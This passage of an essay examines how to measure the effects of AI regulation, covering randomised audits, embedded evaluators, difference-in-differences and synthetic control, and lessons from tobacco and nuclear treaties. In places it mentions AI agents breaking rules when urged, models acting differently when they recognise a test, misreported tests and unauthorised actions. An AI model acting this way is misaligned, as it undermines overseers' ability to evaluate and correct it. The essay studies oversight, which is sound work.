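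The two Gujarat results are consistent with each other. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so an extra visit to a moderate polluter had few consequences. Honest audits put the worst polluters at risk of a penalty they feared. California's inspectors visited only dangerous industries, where there was presumably more to fix. Nobody randomised the differences between these studies, so this explanation is a hypothesis, though a fairly good one for Gujarat, where the same regulator took part in both experiments.

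If it is right, the number of AI audits will be a poor guide to their effect. An audit that finds no serious fault, or finds one and leads to no consequence, would do little, like an extra visit to a moderately dirty plant. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert disobedience, similarly argues in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions.

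The 2018 study also shows a drawback of randomising. Evaluators can learn a great deal from a lottery, but it sends inspectors to places where they are not much needed. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the federal programme could have averted up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. A regulator can reduce this drawback by always inspecting the most dangerous sites and choosing at random from the rest.

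### What a regulator could decide by lot

The same compromise would suit AI. A regulator with the capacity for ten deep audits a year might use five on the models that looked most dangerous and choose the other five at random from the next twenty. Comparing those five with the fifteen that weren't chosen would show whether a deep audit changed anything, at least for models of middling risk.

Gujarat's reform would carry over most directly. A public body could assign auditors to some developers at random and pay them from a levy, while other developers kept hiring their own. A second team would then repeat a sample of the tests in both groups. The outcome would be the gap between the auditors' reported results and the second team's findings, which would be available within months. One obstacle is that Gujarat had numerical limits on emissions, while California lets each developer set its own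 thresholds. The auditors and the second team would have to agree on a test that both could run in the same way.

A regulator could also randomise when a duty starts. *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials*, by Jacobzone, Bowers and colleagues (2025) for the OECD, recommends waiting lists and staggered roll-outs because they delay a programme for some people without denying it to anyone. For example, the regulator could stagger the first audits over successive quarters and draw lots to decide which developers go first.

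Randomisation does not solve the problem of rare events, because an experiment that measured catastrophes would need about as many of them as a before-and-after comparison does. Randomly assigning AI oversight can therefore only show its effect on things that happen often, such as misreported tests or unauthorised actions by models.

### Six developers, twenty draws

Few companies train frontier models, and this limits an experiment even when the outcome is common. Suppose a regulator draws three of six developers for continuous on-site auditing and compares the six incident counts a year later. The number of ways to choose three from six is

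6! / (3! × 3!) = 20.

If auditing has no effect, each developer would have had the same count whether or not it was drawn for an audit. The best possible result for auditing is that the three audited developers have the three lowest counts. One draw in 20 produces that result by chance, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05, however large the effect. If one audited developer swaps ranks with an unaudited one, the p-value is at least 0.10. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that auditing does harm, doubles the minimum to 0.10.

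With ten developers, five of them treated, there would be 252 draws and the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.004. Staggering the start dates also lowers the minimum, because six developers can start one after another in 720 orders, which gives about 0.0014. No comparison group remains once the last developer has started, so a staggered design suits effects that appear within a quarter or two. If no developer has an incident, every possible draw fits the data equally well and the p-value is 1.

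Randomising models instead of companies gives an experiment more units to assign. There are about 155 million ways to choose 15 of 30 models for an audit. But models from the same company share its staff, security and monitoring software. If the audit of one model exposes a hole in the monitoring, the company will probably close it for all its models. The unaudited models then improve too, so the experiment shows little difference between the two groups in the cases where the audit helped most. The experiment can also overstate the benefit of audits if a company moves its riskiest work to models that were not selected for audit.

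Such a comparison misses effects on the whole industry. A published audit might teach rival companies something, or the prospect of an audit might make every developer more careful. Levine told Congress that the California study had the same gap, because its method could not measure how the threat of inspection affected other workplaces. An evaluator could randomise the threat itself, by telling some developers they have a 10% chance of being audited and others a 50% chance, but the sample size would then again be the number of developers.

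### Coin tosses inside an agent's work

Sample sizes are largest when experiments randomise checks on the individual actions of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) used a computerised coin toss each time an agent proposed to use a tool, to decide whether a stronger model would review the proposal first or it would go ahead unreviewed. Each run contains many such proposals, so one set of runs can show which kinds of action benefit from a check.

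The benefits of review varied widely. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing the agent's use of one tool for building timestamps raised its score by an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). For time and calculation tasks as a whole, the estimate was 1.8 points, with an interval that included zero. The researchers examined 49 overlapping groups of actions without correcting for multiple comparisons, so two or three would be expected to stand out by chance. They treat such findings as candidates for a separate trial.

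In another test, the researchers randomised whether a coding agent received a message urging it to break the rules. The message raised violations by 9.4 percentage points when the agent had one attempt left, compared with 3.3 points after its first failure, which suggests that monitoring should be closest on the last attempt. The agents were small models on standard benchmarks, and the method assumes that one run does not affect another, which may not hold for agents that share files or instructions. Still, a developer could use this design on its own systems today to get causal evidence about one safeguard, though not about the law that led the company to install it.

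### The auditors of 2026

In autumn 2026, two leading developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks, because a model can already do damage while only the developer's own staff are using it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

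OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (Dobler (2026), *OpenAI holt vier unabhängige Prüfer ins eigene Haus*). Their terms are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with limited access for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. They also fall short of what GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended in September, which was continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter.

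In their current form, these arrangements cannot show whether embedded auditors reduce harm, because the companies volunteered and negotiated the terms. If Anthropic has fewer incidents next year than a company without embedded evaluators, the reason may be whatever led Anthropic to invite them. The annual audits that Illinois requires from January 2028 avoid this problem because developers cannot opt out, but the duty starts for every covered developer at once, so there is no unaudited group for comparison.

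Some features would make a test possible. METR works at both companies and could use the same protocol at each, much as some Gujarat auditors worked under both systems. OpenAI could assign assessors to models at random. Transluce's pilot already resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat, because its staff review how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Illinois will have new audits every year, and the auditor or the depth of the audit could be varied at random in each round, if the state's rules allow it.

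### Fairness, gaming and secrecy

Companies may object that random assignment treats similar companies differently. Jacobzone and colleagues argue that randomising is justified when nobody knows whether a programme works, and that it can be the fairest way to share out something scarce. They also want participants to be able to refuse. This is harder to arrange for AI than for most social policy, because the people at risk from an unaudited model are mostly members of the public who have not been asked for their consent.

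In the running example, the rule halves a 2% annual risk of catastrophe. Delaying it for half the industry for six months would add about a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, assuming that each developer contributes equally to the risk. That is a large added risk for an experiment that can measure only lesser harms, and a good reason to give every developer the basic safeguards and randomise only additional measures.

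A more practical worry is that a developer that knows which model the auditors will examine can fix problems in that model and neglect the others. Gujarat's plants could also game their audits, because auditors arranged visits in advance and a plant could run its pollution controls just for the day. Unannounced repeat readings and a survey months later made this tactic less useful, and AI auditors could use both methods. But a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Surprise visits to the company would not solve that, so auditors would need records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

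Secrecy is the hardest of the three to answer. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted. A randomised trial needs less than a full report, perhaps one or two agreed figures for each model, and a public body could hold those figures and publish only the comparison. With six developers, however, competitors may learn a good deal about each one even from an average over three of them.

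## Comparing places and times with and without a rule

Legislatures almost never assign laws at random, but they pass them at different times, so an evaluator can compare a state that has passed a law with states that have not. This comparison may be confounded, because a state's reasons for passing a law may also affect how much harm it suffers. Difference-in-differences and synthetic control remove some of this confounding.

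### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a state requires banks to screen calls for AI voice scams. The table gives imaginary figures for scams per 100,000 residents in that state and in two states without the law.

| | Two years before | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated state | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| State A | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| State B | 14 | 16 | 20 |

A before-and-after comparison finds no effect, because the figure was 12 both times. But scams rose elsewhere. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change in an unregulated state from the change in the regulated one. With state A as the comparison, the effect is

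(12 − 12) − (11 − 10) = −1,

or one scam fewer per 100,000 residents. With state B, it is (12 − 12) − (20 − 16) = −4.

The subtraction removes any difference between the states that stays constant. For example, State B may have more scams because its residents are older, but this drops out if age adds the same number every year. The method relies on the *parallel-trends assumption* that, without the law, the figure in the regulated state would have changed by as much as the figure in the comparison state. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, so researchers usually check whether the trends were parallel before it. In the example, all three states rose by 2 before the law, yet one comparison gives an effect four times as large as the other, so at most one of the two comparison states can satisfy the assumption.

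The assumption would be doubtful for SB 53, because the large developers with the heaviest duties probably also employ more safety staff. If the extra staff prevent the same number of incidents every year, the difference cancels out. If they prevent more incidents as models become more capable, the estimate of the law's effect would wrongly include the growing gap.

### Synthetic control, step by step

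Even if no single state closely resembles the regulated state, a mixture of states might. *Synthetic control* builds that mixture from a donor pool, the set of places that had no such rule and suffered no comparable shock of their own. The evaluator gives each donor a weight, chosen so that the weighted average matches the regulated place before the rule. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one.

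In the example, the weight w on state A has to satisfy

8w + 14(1 − w) = 10,

which gives w = 2/3 and leaves 1/3 for state B. The same weights also reproduce the following year, since 10 × 2/3 + 16 × 1/3 = 12. After the law, the mixture stands in for the counterfactual. It comes to 11 × 2/3 + 20 × 1/3 = 14, while the regulated state had 12, so the estimated effect is −2.

Matching outcomes over a long period helps account for influences that nobody has measured. If a mixture of unregulated states follows the regulated state through twenty years of ups and downs, it probably responds to those influences in a similar way, even if their strength varies from year to year. Two years is far too short, and Abadie (2021) warns in *Using Synthetic Controls* that even a perfect fit over a short period may be a coincidence. He also advises against using the method when no mixture fits well.

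The last step is a placebo test. The evaluator pretends that state A passed the law, builds a synthetic version of it from the other states, and measures the resulting gap. After doing this for every donor, the evaluator ranks the real gap among the placebo gaps. Some places are harder to match than others, so researchers usually rank places by the ratio of the average squared gap after the rule to the average squared gap before it. If the regulated place has the highest ratio of N places, the p-value is 1/N. With only two donors, the p-value cannot fall below 1/3, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 donors.

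### California's tobacco programme

The classic application is also a Californian law, Proposition 99, which voters passed in 1988. It raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack, paid for anti-smoking campaigns, and prompted many local smoking bans. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) estimated the law's effect on cigarette sales from yearly data for 1970 to 2000.

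They excluded the District of Columbia, four states that had started large tobacco programmes and seven that had raised cigarette taxes steeply, which left 38 donor states. The best match for California was a weighted average of 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut, with zero weight on every other state. In 1988, cigarette sales were 90.1 packs a head in California, 91.6 in this synthetic California and 114.2 in the plain average of the 38 states.

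The two lines separated soon after the law took effect. By 2000, annual sales in California were about 26 packs a head below the synthetic figure. From 1989 to 2000 they averaged almost 20 packs lower, a fall of about 25%. In the placebo tests, California's ratio of about 130 was higher than any of the 38 donors' ratios, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026.

The choice of donors made a large difference. An earlier regression by Fichtenberg and Glantz compared California with the rest of the country and estimated a reduction of about 14 packs per person by 1997, while the synthetic control gives 24 for the same year. Abadie and colleagues think part of the gap arose because the rest of the country included states such as Massachusetts and Florida, which had copied California. If anti-smoking sentiment also spread from California to Utah and reduced sales there, the true effect was larger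 than their own estimate of 26 packs. Smuggling would make the true effect smaller than the estimate, because smuggled cigarettes don't appear in the sales figures, but the researchers judged that only massive smuggling could explain the result.

The study benefited from nineteen years of earlier data, dozens of untreated states, a large effect and an outcome that millions of people produce every day. Even so, the researchers stopped at 2000 because so many states adopted tobacco measures around then that few untreated states remained for comparison. The same could happen sooner with AI laws, since three states passed frontier AI laws within about a year.

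### Deepfakes after the TAKE IT DOWN Act

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) applies the method to a harm from AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, announced that it was closing because it had lost a critical service provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on three other sites: the anonymous message board 4chan and two large pornography forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them.

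The study counted posts for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. On each site, the treated unit was a section devoted to deepfakes or similar material, and the donors were sections for other kinds of pornography. The intervention was the pair of events in late April and early May.

| Section | Extra posts a week | Units ranked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 27 | 0.037 |
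| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests for images | +3,294 | 10 | 0.100 |

Website A's deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the period, so an extra 737 is a large increase. The section also gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than its synthetic counterpart. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's requests board and found that 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, often of a girlfriend, classmate or colleague. They conclude that the law and the closure moved activity between sites without reducing it.

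In three of the five comparisons, the treated section had the highest ratio of all the units, so the p-value is one divided by the number of units. For 4chan that is 1/10. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count this as significant because no lower value was possible, but the treated section would still rank highest by chance one time in ten. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, so its recovery from the outage overlaps with the intervention.

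Timing also complicates the estimate for Website A. Posts there began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote, possibly because users anticipated the law. The usual remedy is to backdate the intervention to a point before anyone could have reacted. The researchers chose 16 March, the deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act for sites to assess their risks from illegal content. The estimate barely changed, at 763 extra posts a week, but it could now reflect the British law, the American one or both, and the data cannot separate them. The data also cannot separate the effect of the American law from that of the closure of MrDeepfakes, which would send users to other sites even if the law deterred some of them.

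A more basic doubt is whether the donors are a fair comparison. AI image tools were improving and spreading throughout the period, so sections for AI images would probably have outgrown sections for other pornography without any law. On Website B the "AI-generated" label was fairly new, so part of the rise there may come from users learning to apply it. The size of the increase also suggests that migration was not the only cause. MrDeepfakes had collected 48,734 posts over about seven years, or about 130 a week. Even if it was much busier towards the end, its former users are unlikely to account for 737 extra posts a week on Website A and far more on 4chan.

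Displacement can also affect the donor sections. Someone who arrives from MrDeepfakes may also post in Website A's other sections, which raises the synthetic control and hides part of the increase. If a regular user switches to deepfakes from a section that counts towards the synthetic control, the treated section gains a post while the synthetic control falls by a fraction of one, so the gap overstates the increase. The Act also covers genuine intimate images, so it may have affected some donor sections directly.

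The study is therefore decent evidence that passing the law did not quickly shrink this activity on sites that remained open, but weak evidence that the law caused the growth. It also tests the law's announcement more than its enforcement, because the researchers found no sign that the sites were taking images down. To judge total harm, they would have had to subtract the posts that no longer appeared on MrDeepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point to a precedent for displacement. In 2018, two large sites for sex advertisements closed within weeks of Congress passing bills against sex trafficking, and within months advertising had grown on offshore sites beyond the reach of American law.

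### AI in election campaigns

State election laws should suit these methods better, because many states have passed them and many have not. By the end of 2025, 24 American states required labels on AI-generated election content and two prohibited some of it. Nearly all of these laws applied only to deceptive material. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) assembled data on 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025 for *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*. They ran AI detectors on the text and images they could find on campaign websites, in emails and on X.

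The detectors flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images. The researchers found only one website with a statement about AI, and none of the 505 posts with flagged images they checked by hand carried a label. The lack of disclosure does not prove that candidates broke the law, since most AI content is not deceptive.

The researchers estimated the laws' effect with an extension of difference-in-differences to many states and years. This method removes fixed differences between states and changes common to all states in a given year, to isolate whether candidates used less AI once their own state's law was in force. The abstract reports no measurable difference, while the introduction mentions modestly lower use in federal races. The results for each level of office explain both statements. A negative number means less AI content under a law.

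| Candidates | Estimated difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All offices | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

Only the federal interval excludes zero, but the laws may have affected state candidates too, because the estimate for them is nearly as large and its interval easily includes the federal estimate. The federal result is also fragile, because 938 of the 956 federal candidates in the data set ran in 2024, leaving hardly any earlier federal candidates from the same state to compare them with. Since the federal estimate depends on before-and-after changes within states, it must rest on a handful of special elections.

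The estimate also looks too big. Candidates for the US House in 2024 averaged about 0.06 on the paper's main measure of AI content, which runs from 0 to 1. If the two scales are comparable, a reduction of 0.035 would mean that laws aimed at deceptive content had cut AI content of all kinds by more than half. Based on the gun-law simulations, we would expect a significant result from a study with little power to be exaggerated in this way.

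A second regression in the same paper gives the opposite result. It compares candidates with and without a law more directly, adjusting for party, funding and incumbency. Candidates had 5.7% more AI content under disclosure laws and 14.8% more under prohibitions. Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that these differences are not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. Only 14 states changed status during the study, and the researchers had to drop about 45% of candidates for lack of material. The data are best read as showing no clear effect on the amount of AI content. They cannot show whether the laws reduced deception, because the detectors cannot distinguish a misleading deepfake from a press release edited by a chatbot.

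### Costs are easier to measure than benefits

In spring 2023 ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, after the country's data protection authority accused its maker of breaching the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. The ban was useful to economists because it came too suddenly for anyone to prepare and affected Italy but not its neighbours.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in total. It tracked their public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub for the eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut the developers' output of code and new projects by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's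 code rose by 9.6%. An earlier study by Kreitmeir and Raschky covered only the four days on either side of the start of the ban. It found no significant overall effect on output, although less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few because software projects move through longer cycles.

These studies measured the output developers lost because of the ban. Neither estimated whether the ban protected anyone's privacy, which was its purpose. The omission is understandable, because lost output starts on the first day, affects thousands of people and appears in dated GitHub records, while a prevented privacy breach leaves no record and might not have happened until years later.

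The same asymmetry would distort a review of AI safety rules. The rule in the running example, which halves the risk of a catastrophe, saves more than $10 million a year in expected losses. Suppose it costs developers $5 million a year. An economist could estimate that cost within months, but no comparison of places would detect the benefit. Reviewers who counted only measured effects would recommend repealing the rule, even though its expected benefit is more than twice its cost.

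Supporters of a rule can abuse this argument, because a useless rule also has no measurable benefits, so they still have to defend their estimate of the risk. Measurements of a rule's downsides can also be misleading. A sudden ban on a tool that people already rely on probably disrupts their work more than a rule they had a year to prepare for, and a four-week study is too short to show how well they would have adapted.

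### When almost every country signs

When everyone adopts a rule together, no comparison group is left. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty adopted in 2003, now binds 181 countries. The few that stayed out are too unusual to represent the rest, and comparisons with them are confounded because a country's reasons for joining a treaty can also affect its outcomes.

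Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, therefore used the world's past as the counterfactual. They collected data on cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which account for more than 95% of the world's cigarette consumption. One analysis, an interrupted time series like the one for metal detectors, tested whether the yearly change in consumption shifted after 2003. A second used data from before 2003 to estimate how consumption depended on a country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development, then predicted later consumption from the later values of those factors.

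Global consumption was already falling, and neither analysis found that it fell faster after the treaty. By 2008 the average adult smoked 150 cigarettes a year more than the model had predicted. This isn't evidence of harm, because the 95% prediction interval extended to 364 cigarettes above the prediction. With an interval that wide, the treaty could also have reduced smoking by a few hundred cigarettes per adult a year without the result falling outside it.

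The global figure combined opposite results in richer and poorer countries. Ten years after the treaty, the average adult in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while the average adult in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. Hoffman and his co-authors suggest that tobacco companies shifted their marketing from strictly regulated countries to those with looser rules. If so, the treaty may have helped some countries and harmed others. But rising incomes in Asia could also explain part of the increase.

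In a later study, *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion. They examined 170 countries, excluding China, and counted smokers under 25 instead of cigarettes. They projected each group's pre-ratification trend forward and found 24 million fewer young smokers ten years after ratification than those trends implied. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 million to 47.6 million, so the data are compatible with almost no effect and with a very large one.

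The two studies also differ on where the treaty worked. Among young people, Paraje and colleagues found the steepest improvement in low-income countries, while in high-income countries the share who smoked fell more slowly than its earlier trend. Hoffman and colleagues had found nearly the reverse for cigarettes per adult. Both could be right, since teenagers and heavy smokers may respond differently. But the contrast also shows how much the results depend on the assumed trend. Paraje and colleagues chose among five combinations of straight and curved trends for each group of countries, and a curve that fits the past well can give a quite different ten-year forecast from a straight line.

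Researchers agree more about the treaty's effect on national policies, the first step toward affecting people's health. *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, which draws on evidence from an expert group and visits to countries, concludes that the treaty contributed substantially to national tobacco policies. That finding is consistent with Hoffman's result if many governments adopted the policies without enforcing them.

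Forecasting from past data would be much harder for AI than for tobacco. The tobacco researchers had more than thirty years of data on a product that hardly changed. A forecast of AI misuse for 2028 based on the years before 2026 would have to assume that the relationships in the earlier data still held for far more capable models.

### Why frontier developers are hard to compare

People in California use the same models as people in states with no frontier AI law, such as Texas, so comparing harm between the states can hide the effect of California's law, SB 53. Suppose SB 53 leads developers to improve their safeguards, and cases of serious misuse fall from 10 to 5 a year in each state. Difference-in-differences then gives (5 − 10) − (5 − 10) = 0, missing the whole benefit because it reached both states. Abadie lists the absence of such spillovers among the conditions for any comparative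 study, and a single product sold worldwide violates that condition almost completely. Comparing countries has the same problem.

Comparing developers avoids some of this, but there are few of them, and the American laws cover nearly all the leading ones. Developers abroad answer to their own governments and may copy safety methods from American rivals, so they may be a poor comparison group. If a rule covered one developer and not five similar ones, the lowest possible p-value in a placebo test would be 1/6.

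The largest developer may have no valid match. In the tobacco study, New Hampshire sold more cigarettes per head than any other donor state in every year before Proposition 99. A weighted average cannot exceed its highest component, so no mixture of other states could reproduce New Hampshire's sales. The average squared error of its match was 3,437, compared with about 3 for California's. A company with the most capable model or the most users would have the same problem.

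Developers also anticipate these laws. Some companies that published safety frameworks before SB 53 may have done so partly because they expected regulation. Analysts could capture that response by treating the law as if it began before the first voluntary frameworks, but the comparison would then start when models were much weaker, leaving little earlier data to match.

The method fails when the outcome is catastrophes and no developer has ever caused one. Every set of weights then fits the past perfectly, so the fit cannot show which developers are alike. If no catastrophe occurs afterwards either, the gap is zero for every developer and the ratio in the placebo test is zero divided by zero. These problems add to the low statistical power of any study of rare events.

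These methods are more useful for AI rules that target common problems and have local effects, such as state laws on voice scams, automated hiring or election deepfakes. Abadie points out that calculating the weights requires no data from after the law takes effect. Researchers studying the next such law could therefore make their results more credible by publishing the donors and weights beforehand, so that they cannot later adjust them to produce a preferred answer.

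## Arms control: treaty statistics and inspection records

Arms control is the closest precedent for rules against AI catastrophes. The harm is rare and enormous, only a few countries could cause it, and those seeking the means to cause it hide their efforts. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports over fifty years of international monitoring and more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. Researchers have used this record to study whether treaties changed what countries did, while inspectors check only whether a particular country is obeying a treaty.

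### Does the nuclear treaty restrain countries or sort them?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons, forbids them to every other member, and requires those other members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). More than 190 countries have signed, and far fewer have nuclear weapons than President Kennedy feared in 1963. Bressler's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, the first of two essays for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, adds that no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first nuclear test in 2006.

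Pessimists about the treaty reply that it doesn't constrain its members, because the countries that join don't want nuclear weapons and would have gone without them anyway.

A treaty that has no effect can appear to work if the countries that join are mostly those with no interest in nuclear weapons. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 80 have no interest, and each of the other 20 has a 10% chance of pursuing the weapons in a given year, whether or not it joins. All 80 uninterested countries join, along with five of the others. The average chance is then 5 × 10% / 85, or about 0.6%, among members and 10% among non-members, so members are 17 times less likely to pursue weapons.

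Bressler's second essay, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why this self-selection is so hard to remove from the data. It describes three types of member:

- Type 1 never wanted nuclear weapons and gives up nothing by joining.
- Type 2 was planning to pursue them but joined reluctantly, because of pressure from allies, the offer of civilian nuclear technology or fear of becoming a pariah. Inspections and the threat of sanctions or force then put the weapons out of reach.
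- Type 3 joined under one government and later came under leaders who regret it. They stay because expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans.

The treaty restrains the second and third types of country but not the first. A researcher cannot tell the types apart, because every country has a reason to pose as the first type, and a country that really is the first type may still come under suspicion.

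The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tallied 13 quantitative studies of whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reduces proliferation. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. If the treaty had no effect, and the studies were independent and unbiased, only about one in forty would find a significant reduction by chance, so six is far more than expected. But the studies draw on much the same countries and years, and countries that don't want nuclear weapons may be more likely to join, which could bias all the studies in the same direction. Governments also keep weapons programmes secret, so their starting and ending dates are uncertain, and there are so few cases that reclassifying a handful can change a study's conclusion.

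### Matching members with non-members

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to deal with self-selection directly. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty by a given year, as a guide to what it wanted beforehand. They then paired country-years (one country in one year) that were alike on this estimate and on other variables, except that only one country had joined. For example, if two countries each had a 60% estimated chance of having ratified and only one had done so, the other could indicate how the first would have behaved outside the treaty.

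In a regression on the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14% for treaty members and 6.65% for non-members, nearly six times as high. This ratio is more informative than either percentage, because the percentages depend on which country-years were matched.

Bressler considers this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that any method can fully isolate the treaty's effect. Nobody can assign membership at random, and joining is so closely tied to a government's intentions that the question may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call fundamentally unidentified. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, and governments that want a bomb try to hide their intentions.

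Fuhrmann and Lupu replied with a sensitivity analysis, which tests how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn a result. They found that it would have to be quite strong to change the direction of theirs. By a rule from epidemiology, a hidden trait could account for the whole gap between 6.65% and 1.14% only if it were at least 5.8 times as common among the matched non-members as among the matched members, and made pursuing weapons at least 5.8 times as likely. Statisticians used the same reasoning to argue that no hidden trait was likely to explain why smokers got lung cancer more often.

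The argument is less reassuring here because a secret wish for nuclear weapons is an obvious alternative explanation. It affects both whether a country joins the treaty and whether it starts a weapons programme, and in the imaginary world of 100 countries it was 17 times as common outside the treaty as inside. Matching should already have accounted for the part of that wish that shows in a country's observable circumstances. The rest would have to be split very unevenly between members and non-members to explain the whole gap in risk, though it could easily explain some of it. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the NPT restrained some countries, but weak evidence that it cut the risk sixfold.

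Another possible confounder is pressure from the superpowers. Bressler's first essay for CSIS discusses a model by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman in which the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to hold back their allies. If that pressure made countries both join the treaty and give up their weapons plans, some of the treaty's apparent effect is due to the superpowers. Their pressure can't be the full explanation, because China, France, Argentina and Brazil joined after the Cold War, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

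Inspection findings also count against the pessimists' view. In North Korea and Iran, IAEA findings gave other governments information they used to justify sanctions and threats. Bressler concludes that without the treaty there might have been more proliferation, and that proliferation would at least have been easier to carry out and harder to stop. The second claim is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on guessing what any government secretly wanted.

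### Treaties in general

A team that included Steven Hoffman and Mathieu Poirier, who also worked on the tobacco treaty, reviewed the evidence on treaties of every kind. The team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, according to Hoffman's summary, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders). Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to pool their results in a meta-analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

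Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime issues and security, the pooled effects were not significant. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, identifies enforcement as the only design choice that might help in those five groups. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

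The review is weaker evidence about security treaties than its headline suggests. Poirier and Hoffman themselves group treaties that did not work with treaties that nobody has studied rigorously enough. Security treaties often target rare events, so even a valuable one could easily fail to produce a significant result. To compare outcomes as different as exports and child labour, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. This makes the problem worse, because a Z-statistic rises with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, and there is far more data on trade than on nuclear weapons.

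The finding about enforcement has its own selection problem, since governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already expect to obey. A treaty's text is also a poor guide to how strictly it is enforced. The NPT contains no penalties, but members suspected of breaching it have faced sanctions and air strikes.

Studies found the largest effects when they measured from the date of signing, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from the date the treaty came into force. Hoffman and Poirier suggest that the negotiations themselves change behaviour, through attention and peer pressure. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change course for other reasons, in which case that decision, rather than the treaty, would explain the change.

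The result on transparency is the most worrying one for AI governance, because California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. But it is only weak evidence against SB 53, because the law applies to companies instead of governments and the state can fine them.

### Iraq, missed and then disbelieved

Inspectors produce another kind of evidence. A clean inspection report is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on where the inspectors could go.

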